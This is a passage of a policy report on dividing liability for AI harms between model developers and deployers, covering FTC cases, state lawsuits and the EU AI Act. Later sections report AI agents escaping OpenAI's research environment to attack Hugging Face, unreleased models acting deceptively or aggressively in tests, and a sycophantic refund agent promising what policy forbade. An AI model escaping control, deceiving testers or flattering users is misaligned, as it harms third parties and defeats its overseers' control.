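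A regulator would also have to measure safety to enforce a floor, and a safety level of 0.49 has no obvious meaning for a chatbot. An authority could count wrong answers about product returns, but that wouldn't measure how the chatbot handles a customer's personal data.

In both models, companies can always pay their fines. But a rule that leaves a deployer with a profit of only 0.005 makes it nearly judgment-proof, because it has almost no money to pay a fine. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when the FTC sued, and it paid no fine. A company that expects to close has little reason to worry about a penalty that would arrive three years later.

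Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic harm and considers ordinary errors that become gradually rarer with more training. Laufer and colleagues represent safety as a single number that rises smoothly with effort. Neither covers an AI system that works safely for a year and then helps someone attack a power grid. If such an attack caused $100 billion of harm and regulators could make the responsible company pay one time in five, the fine under the formula would be $500 billion. Hardly any company could pay that, and deployers certainly couldn't.

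### The case for making developers pay

The simplest reason to hold developers liable is that they can afford to pay for harm. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2003) examines products whose users injure other people. In its model, it is best to hold only users liable when they can afford to pay for the injuries. When they can't, they take too little care, buy products with too few safety features and use them too much. The best rule is then usually to make the user pay first and the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

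Under this rule, the deployer pays $5 million of the $50 million fine and the developer pays $45 million. With a one in five chance of being caught, the deployer expects to lose $1 million and the developer $9 million, which together equal the $10 million of harm. Retraining the model would cut the harm to $4 million and the fine to $20 million, so the developer's expected loss would fall to $3 million. That $6 million saving exceeds the $2 million cost of retraining, so the developer would retrain the model. It would also have a reason to make the deployer monitor its transcripts, since the deployer still has no reason of its own to do so.

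Hay and Spier found that the rule can distort sales when the customers who value a product most are also the most likely to cause harm, and distort safety when some customers are richer than others. In either case, holding only the users liable may be better. A developer that has to cover its customers' shortfalls might also turn away small firms, whose fines it would have to pay.

Trout goes further for catastrophes, proposing that frontier developers be liable even if they weren't careless, that nobody else be liable to the victims, and that total liability be capped. Frontier developers would have to carry insurance, because even they couldn't pay for a large enough disaster. Trout also worries that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the risks. An insurance premium would make them pay something for the risk in advance, whatever they believe about it.

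The model for this is nuclear power, where American insurers send engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. The parallel is imperfect because the utilities that run the plants buy this insurance, and they are closer to deployers than to developers. Trout's proposal also would not help the coffee-machine customer, because it covers only events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

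Others would accept negligence, a weaker rule than strict liability. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually treat a breach of safety standards as strong evidence of that failure, as Lawfare explains. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of this approach for developers of general-purpose models. Negligence spares careful developers, but a court must decide what counts as careful testing of such a model, and a customer must prove that the developer fell short.

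Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* separates physical injuries from bad advice. For some physical harms, Logue would replace lawsuits with a federal scheme like workers' compensation, under which the company pays fixed benefits regardless of fault. Financial and legal advice needs a different approach because either the developer or the adviser may be able to prevent a mistake at the lowest cost. A chatbot misquoting a returns policy is more like bad financial advice than a physical injury, so the appliance chain would probably fall outside Logue's scheme.

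Enforcement may also deter useful products. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* cites research showing that traditional liability rules often discourage beneficial development. Curl and Rozenshtein say interventions become blunter the further upstream they are. A developer that had to pay for every customer's mistakes might block legal or medical questions entirely, even for deployers who check the answers properly.

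Shifting all liability to the vendor would remove the deployer's reason to be careful. Rite Aid's staff could have caught some of their mistakes by looking at the pictures in the alerts, and payments from the vendor would not have made them look.

### The case for joint liability

Sharing liability gives both the developer and the deployer a reason to prevent harm, provided that each bears a large enough share. In the $10 million example, retraining costs the developer $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so the developer gains from retraining if it bears more than a third of the harm. Monitoring costs the deployer $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm, so the deployer must also bear more than a third. Both will act under any split that gives each more than a third, as long as both can pay and the expected fine matches the harm.

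If fines are too small, splitting them between the developer and the deployer can increase harm. Suppose the regulator catches one offender in five and fines it only twice the harm. If the deployer alone is liable, monitoring reduces its expected fines by $1.2 million and costs $1 million, so it monitors. If the regulator splits the fine equally, monitoring reduces the deployer's expected fines by only $600,000, so it stops. Retraining would reduce the developer's expected fines by $1.2 million but cost $2 million, so the developer doesn't retrain. Harm rises from $7 million back to $10 million.

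*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems* (2025) proves that holding contestants and their managers jointly liable never reduces cheating when the expected fine is low, and may increase it. If the expected fine is high enough, joint liability can reduce cheating without that risk. Regulators who want developers and deployers to share liability should therefore raise the expected fine first, by catching more offenders or fining them more.

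Another argument for sharing liability comes from *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024), which studies supply chains where an early failure makes all later firms fail too. The paper finds that the efficient rules make later firms bear part of the loss, even though they did not cause it, because they might have failed anyway. If a faulty model causes a $100 loss on a sale that a shop would have mishandled one time in five even with a good model, by this reasoning it seems fair for the shop to bear about $20. This supports keeping some of the liability on deployers, but not all of it, when the fault is clearly upstream.

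*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes dividing liability according to the source of the problem and whether the system keeps changing. Its example is a car park whose cameras read number plates, a system that hardly changes once it is installed. The developer should update the software if the country changes the design of its plates, and the car park should deal with drivers who fool the cameras with fake plates.

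A chatbot connected to a large language model keeps changing because its makers update it with new data and user feedback. For problems that come from people's behaviour, such as attempts to feed the chatbot biased data, Kretschmer and colleagues would make the developer and deployer jointly liable. They think this would encourage the two to find quick fixes together, since the developer can't retrain the model for every complaint.

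They would also forbid developers from passing this duty down the supply chain by contract. The ban would stop a developer from making a small vendor cover its legal costs, as OpenAI's terms do now, but it wouldn't stop the developer from charging more. If Tsoy is right, the vendor would pay about the same through higher prices. The ban would matter most where Tsoy's assumptions fail. A vendor that would have gone bankrupt before paying can't bear the loss for the developer, and a developer would have a reason to do safety work that customers can't see.

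Dividing liability also depends on being able to tell what went wrong. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) considers AI that acts as a doctor, and patients who may or may not follow its advice. If the records distinguish the AI's mistakes from the patient's, the law can charge the AI's operator for only the AI's mistakes. If they don't, any payment that disciplines the AI also protects careless patients from the results of their choices. Similarly, if a developer had to pay whenever the cause of a failure was unclear, a shop using its AI would have less reason to keep good logs.

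Chan warns that developers can shape these records too. A developer that expects claims can design its product to log whatever would help its defence, such as every warning the customer ignored, and leave out the model's signs of uncertainty. A law that makes both companies liable would work better if it also specified what each must record.

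## Cases brought against developers

Authorities in the United States and Europe have already used existing laws against companies that make AI systems, so sharing liability between deployers and developers may not require new legislation. Most of the authorities' legal arguments work better against a company that sells to the public than against one that supplies a model to other businesses.

### False claims about a product

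The simplest charge is that a seller misdescribed its product. The regulator compares the seller's claims with the evidence behind them and doesn't have to find out why the system fails. The FTC announced three settlements of this kind between September and December 2024.

| Company | Product | Claim the FTC attacked | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Legal chatbot for the public | It could stand in for a human lawyer | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no such claims without evidence |
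| Evolv | Weapon scanners for schools and other venues | It detected weapons and ignored harmless items | No unsupported claims, and some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition for home security systems | It had no racial or gender bias | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable tests |

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a lawyer. Evolv's scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. IntelliVision advertised that it had trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

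The order against Evolv helped deployers the most because it let some schools leave long contracts that they couldn't easily have left otherwise. Losing those contracts probably cost Evolv more than promising to advertise honestly.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software, the same kind that Rite Aid misused. Rite Aid's original vendor had refused to vouch for the software's accuracy, which may be one reason the FTC did not bring a case against that vendor. A supplier can therefore try to avoid a false-claims case by claiming less, without improving its product.

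Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure or to hire an independent auditor, and to warn hospitals about harmful uses it knows of.

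A hospital could hardly have checked the supplier's claim that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contained a severe error. To be 95% sure of it, someone would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were a hundred times the advertised one, a hospital that read 500 summaries would still have a 61% chance of finding none. Holding the supplier to its figures takes much less work than having every hospital test them.

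OpenAI and Anthropic give regulators less to work with, at least in their contracts, because they don't promise business customers accurate answers.

### A tool for writing fake reviews

A company can also break the law by giving others the means to deceive. The FTC accused Rytr of this in September 2024. Rytr's AI writing assistant had a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. A user could type a few words and receive a review with specific details that the user had never supplied. According to the FTC, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling any service for writing reviews.

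The FTC's commissioners split 3–2 over Rytr's review-writing feature. The majority thought its only likely use was to fake reviews, since an honest reviewer doesn't need invented details. The dissenters, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, thought it could help an honest customer with a first draft. Ferguson noted that people also use pencils and word processors to write lies. The dissenters also objected that the FTC had not identified any reader whom a Rytr review had misled.

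Ferguson became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the agency to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to the law firm BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026). In December, the two sitting commissioners cancelled the Rytr order, largely for the reasons Ferguson had given in his dissent.

The dissenters had a point about evidence, although an unfair practice only has to be likely to cause injury. The majority's argument was narrower than its critics feared, because it depended on a feature with almost no honest use. It would probably never have applied to the developer of a general-purpose model, because such a model can write fake reviews but also has many honest uses.

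### Vendors as agents

*Mobley v. Workday*, a private lawsuit in a federal court in California, seeks to hold a vendor responsible for decisions its customers make with its software. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software screened out applicants by race, age and disability.

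Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024 because discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday. She distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software, such as a spreadsheet, that only applies an employer's own criteria.

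In May 2025 the judge in the case against Workday allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, a preliminary step that lets the court notify people who may want to join. Workday had told her that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period concerned, so the group could be very large. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

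This argument is easier to make against the vendor than against the developer of the underlying model. If Workday's software ran on another company's general-purpose model, applicants would have to show that employers had also delegated hiring decisions to that company, even though it had never agreed to screen anybody.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot on the Character.AI service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product, which allowed product liability claims to proceed. The judge also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, which had supplied cloud computing to Character Technologies, as a component maker and for aiding and abetting.

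Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), by the lawyer Lena Kempe, concludes that developers of underlying models may face similar claims, depending on how closely their technology is tied to the harm. That may be right, but the Garcia case is weak evidence for it. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and Google's ties to Character Technologies were unusually close because the startup's founders came from Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the argument.

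Kempe advises AI companies to make their clients cover the cost of lawsuits over high-risk uses. If developers take that advice, a court could hold a developer liable and the deployer would still pay, provided it had the money.

### OpenAI's training data

European data protection law can apply to a developer regardless of who its customers are, because a company that trains a model on personal data is the data controller for that training. European regulators fined Clearview on similar grounds, as the company responsible for collecting the data.

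In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told people enough about it. OpenAI had also failed to notify the Garante of a March 2023 data breach and had no system for checking users' ages. The Garante ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue for the period.

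The Court of Rome suspended OpenAI's fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. OpenAI had meanwhile set up a European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority now leads oversight of its continuing use of data. Clearview, by contrast, did not engage or pay. Neither outcome would worry another developer much, although the ICO has since obtained promises from ten developers without fining any.

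### The FTC's proposal on altered answers

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company can deceive people through how it designs its AI model as well as how it advertises it. The commissioners approved the nine-page draft 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to answer as accurately and faithfully as it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal deceives them, whatever its motive.

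Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the FTC's earlier AI cases largely concerned exaggerated claims about capabilities. The proposal would go considerably further, because a developer could be liable for how it trained a model even if all its advertising was true.

But the proposal doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) explains that hallucinations caused by real technical limits would not break the law on their own, though overstating how rarely they happen still could. The proposal would therefore cover a model that its developer had secretly trained to recommend one brand of coffee machine, but not a model that invents a 30-day returns period.

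The FTC is mainly concerned with state law. An executive order from President Trump told the agency to explain how federal law applies to state rules that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI act, which it thinks pushes companies to change their models' answers to suit the state's ideological objectives. It argues that federal law overrides state laws like this one where they conflict.

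A developer might adjust a model that ranks loan applicants to prevent discrimination, as Colorado's law requires. The FTC could call the adjustment deceptive if the developer doesn't disclose it, but PYMNTS's account suggests that telling users would remove the deception. The developer could then comply with both state and federal law, which would leave little conflict for federal law to override. To show a conflict, the FTC would have to persuade a court that disclosure isn't enough or that the Colorado law prevents it.

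The case law is of little help. BCLP points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The real one is a conventional case over misleading claims about a conversational tool.

Deception is also harder to attribute when a developer sells through vendors. The developer could announce the change in a technical notice to its direct customers and leave the vendor and the shop to decide what to tell the shopper. If they told her nothing, it wouldn't be obvious which of the three companies had deceived her.

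### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC has moved faster on safety incidents. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI companies and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The investigation began before the best-known incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model acted outside its tests.

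On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

Requesting marketing materials along with safety records suits a deception case because officials can compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. If a company advertised constant monitoring of its tests but its logs show that nobody was watching, the FTC would not need to prove that the model was defective.

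An unfairness case would be harder. Curi reported that the demands followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in testing. Hacking a website directly harms its owners, so the FTC would have to show that it also caused substantial injury to consumers, perhaps through stolen personal data or a service that stopped working.

*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to bear this out. The evidence is mixed, though, because OpenAI received the same kind of demand for documents,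 and the FTC's spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify.

Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies selling shares list many possible risks, so the warning isn't a forecast. Still, none of the cases against deployers seems to have led a frontier developer to warn investors that it might have to redesign a model.

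An investigative demand may not lead to a case. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a demand of about 20 pages, partly over false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people, and no public case followed.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, so nine state courts may have to consider many of the same claims and could easily reach different conclusions.

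The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it had reason to know otherwise. They say the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also object to its sycophancy, or tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which they see as a way of making people dependent on it. Separately, they claim that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or age checks.

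In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers, who use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. An average is weak evidence about the small number of heavy users whom the lawsuits describe. OpenAI also wants states to adopt policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Arkansas seeks the highest penalties, at $10,000 per violation plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If 200,000 people in Arkansas had each seen a misleading claim and the court counted each viewing as a violation, the basic penalty would be $2 billion. If it counted 40 separate advertisements instead, the basic penalty would be $400,000.

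Arkansas also wants to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). It wants to ban self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. In September, Florida asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT while its case is pending.

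These requests go well beyond what the FTC ordered in any of its false-claims cases. A court that finds advertising misleading would normally order the company to stop misleading people. A judge in Faulkner County, Arkansas, may hesitate to supervise a California company's research on the basis of misleading advertising, and would have no accepted test for whether a model shares human values.

The states have recently gotten results from technology companies. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A settlement with OpenAI might also lead to restrictions on other companies, since a company that has accepted costly restrictions wants its rivals to have them too.

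Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman in state court over harmful advice and a chatbot it calls addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed on 16 November with a different kind of case.

### Harm from unreleased models

According to the California Attorney General's lawsuit over OpenAI's experiments, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The agents should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment but got onto the public internet, and the attack lasted about two and a half days.

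The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with models, that it missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state says the company has refused to give full details of these incidents.

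OpenAI objects that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That is an argument for suing other developers too, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's monitoring failed to notice a two-day attack.

OpenAI was the developer and only user of these models, so there was no shop, bank or hospital for a regulator to hold responsible. There were also no customers to complain and no outside business keeping its own logs. When a deployer's chatbot goes wrong, a regulator can get evidence from the deployer even if the developer is uncooperative. In this case, the main sources of evidence are the victim and the company under investigation.

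Rules for finished products wouldn't have helped much either, because a retailer that tests a released chatbot as thoroughly as the CMA recommends has no effect on an experiment in OpenAI's laboratory.

California relies partly on its Unfair Competition Law, alleging that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how carefully it tested its models. The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. Public nuisance doesn't require the victim to have bought anything from the defendant, so it suits a case where the company attacked was simply connected to the internet.

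Californian authorities have used nuisance law against manufacturers before. Ten cities and counties sued the makers of lead paint, and in 2017 an appeal court held three companies responsible for a nuisance in homes because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies were held responsible even though other firms had sold and applied the paint, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. The parallel with AI is loose, since lead paint stayed on the walls for decades and the attack on Hugging Face was over in days. California will have to show a continuing danger, and it probably lists the other escapes for that purpose.

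Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and other states mention the Hugging Face attack in support of their claims about ChatGPT. In the other states' cases, a judge could examine the experiments without a public nuisance claim, but only as part of an argument that OpenAI misled ChatGPT users.

### When the developer sells to other businesses

Frontier developers have faced scrutiny at least since the summer of 2026. But the lawsuits concern OpenAI's public chatbot, its own statements, and experiments in its laboratory. Each of these arguments applies differently to the developer in the coffee-machine case, whose model reached people through a vendor and a shop.

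| Argument | What the authority or customer would need | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | A misleading claim about accuracy | The developer's terms promise none |
| Means of deception | A product with hardly any honest use | A general-purpose model has thousands |
| Agency | A shop that handed its decisions to the developer | It dealt with the vendor |
| Component liability | A defective component that caused an injury | Product liability rarely covers a purely financial loss |
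| Unlawful processing | Misuse of personal data | A returns policy isn't personal data |
| Secret steering | A deliberate, undisclosed change | The error was an accident |
| Public nuisance | A danger to the community | Customers lost $300 each |

Some of the remedies could still affect businesses that rent the model. If OpenAI settled by adding age checks and parental controls to ChatGPT, the appliance chain would be unaffected, because those features belong to the ChatGPT service. But sycophancy comes largely from training, and it may also be why the chain's refund agent promised an upset customer something that the policy forbade. If a court made OpenAI train its models to give in less easily, and the company used the new version for its business customers as well, the agent might improve without a lawsuit over the refund.

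The FTC could also try the unfairness argument it used against Rite Aid. Suppose a developer updates its language model without testing whether it follows instructions about refunds, and the updated model misleads 20 customers a week at each of 50 retailers. If each customer loses $300, the total loss is $300,000 a week. The FTC could allege that the developer failed to take reasonable steps before the release. The developer would answer that the retailers should have caught the mistake. But the legal standard is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury, and these shoppers had no way to test the model.

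The FTC would still have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the losses, even though a vendor's prompt and a retailer's neglect also contributed. To show this, it would need the developer's internal test results, which it can get through a civil investigative demand. The October 2026 demands cover safety incidents and safeguards, so they may yield little about refund policies.

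## How new laws divide duties between developers and deployers

The FTC would need a developer's internal test results partly because American consumer law has no rule on which company should have run the tests. Lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado have written laws that divide such tasks between developers and deployers. The two laws differ on who must look for flaws, who must warn whom about them, and who pays if they cause harm.

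The strictest rules in both laws cover decisions about such things as jobs and loans, so a hiring tool is a better example for comparing them than a shop's chatbot. Suppose a warehouse company receives 2,000 applications, half of them from women, and screens them with a tool that a vendor built on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The tool scores each CV, and the company interviews everyone above a threshold. It interviews 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%), because the tool marks applicants down for career gaps and more of the women have taken time off to look after children.

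The model may generally penalize career gaps. The vendor may have instructed it to prefer "steady" careers. The company may have made things worse by setting the threshold too high.

### Looking for the flaw under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and credit scoring. The provider (the EU's word for developer) of a hiring tool is the company that puts it on the market, which here is the vendor, even though the vendor didn't train the model. The warehouse company is the deployer, and the frontier developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

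The vendor must do most of the checking. Before selling the tool, it must assess the risks, check for bias, write technical documentation and show that the tool meets the Act's standards, and it must keep monitoring the tool after the sale. Even a vendor that does no training itself must test the tool on data that meet the Act's quality criteria, and a fair sample of old applications would reveal the gap between 30% and 18%. But the vendor assesses its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

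The vendor must also put its name on the system or its documents, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. An inspector can then easily see who made a product that carries another company's logo.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The warehouse company must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, so they may already be deleted if an applicant complains after a year.

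EU law doesn't require a company that deploys an AI tool to test it for bias. Amendments adopted in July 2026 let deployers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, with strict safeguards, but explicitly don't require them to look.

If the company has reason to think that the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and promptly tell the vendor and the national authority. After a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately. This is a change from the cases against deployers. Rite Aid switched face-matching vendors without any duty to report thousands of false matches to either vendor or to a regulator.

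### What the model's developer owes the vendor

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document technical information about them, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). They must share some of it with companies that build on the models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

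The documents go to vendors, not deployers, so the warehouse company learns only what the vendor puts in its instructions. A general description of a model is also unlikely to mention career gaps.

The July amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, go further by requiring the supplier of a model and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. Parliamentary officials wanted this duty to cover developers of general-purpose models and authorities to be able to punish breaches, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. The final text includes both provisions. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but developers of open-source general-purpose models are not.

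OpenAI and Anthropic promise vendors nothing of this kind in their standard terms. Under the written agreement, the vendor could ask how the model treats career gaps and request the access it needs to find out. A small vendor will probably sign whatever the developer's lawyers draft. But the agreement must enable the vendor to comply fully with the Act, so an authority could judge it by that standard.

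### When the deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can also take on the vendor's duties, often without meaning to. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can leave the duties with the vendor.

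Suppose a manager at the warehouse company asks the office's general-purpose AI assistant to rank the CVs instead of using the hiring tool. The assistant's maker never sold it for hiring. If this use counts as changing the assistant's purpose, the warehouse company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's maker no longer counts as that system's provider. The warehouse company would then have to test and document a product that it didn't build and can't inspect.

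The maker would still have to help. Under the Omnibus, this means providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, warning of known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. But the maker does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms might be enough, and most developers' lawyers will probably include one. The warehouse company would then have all of the provider's duties and no right to the maker's help under this rule.

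There is a good case for the rule, because the company chose the use and a developer can't test an office assistant for every job someone might give it. A sensible company facing these duties would buy a hiring tool that its vendor has tested. But the manager may have used the assistant without asking anyone, as Swedish police officers did when they uploaded photographs to Clearview. The opt-out is harder to defend when the developer knows many of its customers ignore the restriction.

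Companies also don't know exactly which changes to an AI system count as substantial modifications. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that AI systems change frequently and that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain.

According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that adapts a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A vendor that tunes the model on 10,000 old CVs probably wouldn't change it that much. The vendor would be responsible for the hiring tool, and the frontier developer would remain responsible for the model.

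### Fines and the authorities that impose them

The vendor and the warehouse company face the same maximum fine. *Chapter XII*, on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The Omnibus applies the same limits to a supplier that breaks its duty to help. The European Commission's *Article 101* also lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

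| Company in the example | Annual turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | €40 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Warehouse company | €2 billion | €60 million |
| Small vendor | €20 million | €600,000 |

The turnovers are invented, but in general the company with the main duty to find the flaw faces the smallest fine. A €600,000 fine would hurt a small vendor as much, in proportion, as €60 million would hurt the warehouse company, but it would still be far less than the harm if 200 employers had used the same tool. Authorities must consider the number of people affected and each company's degree of responsibility, but they can't exceed the maximum fine.

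The women who missed an interview get none of the money. The AI Act has no compensation scheme, so they would have to sue under discrimination law, and the obvious defendant is the employer.

Different regulators may also handle different parts of the investigation. National authorities supervise the vendor and the warehouse company, while only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If the fault lies in the model, a national authority can fine the vendor for failing to catch it but must leave any action against the developer to the Commission.

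If the frontier developer sold its own hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office alone would supervise both the model and the tool. If it sold through vendors instead, no single regulator would oversee the whole product. The Omnibus allows the office to inspect premises, order access to systems, make a company's promises binding and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company doesn't comply. National authorities would still supervise employers that only use the tool.

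### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
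| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, including duties of deployers and suppliers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Formal enforcement of the rules already in effect began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start the same day, but the Omnibus delayed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards and guidance were ready, according to CERRE, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

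The delay favors the vendor and the developer over the warehouse company, though a vendor can reasonably object to having to meet unfinished standards. Until December 2027, the warehouse company is still responsible for its hiring decisions under discrimination and data protection law, but the AI Act doesn't require the vendor to test the tool or the developer to help the vendor.

The high-risk rules don't cover a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones under the exemption. A vendor that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the Act's tests for years. If correcting the bias against career gaps took a significant redesign, the correction would bring in all the duties at once, which would give the vendor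 a reason not to make it. Tools meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This exemption may protect a vendor less if its tool is built on someone else's model. If a new version of the model counts as a significant change to the tool's design, the model's developer could end the vendor's exemption by releasing an update.

### A ban aimed at the developer

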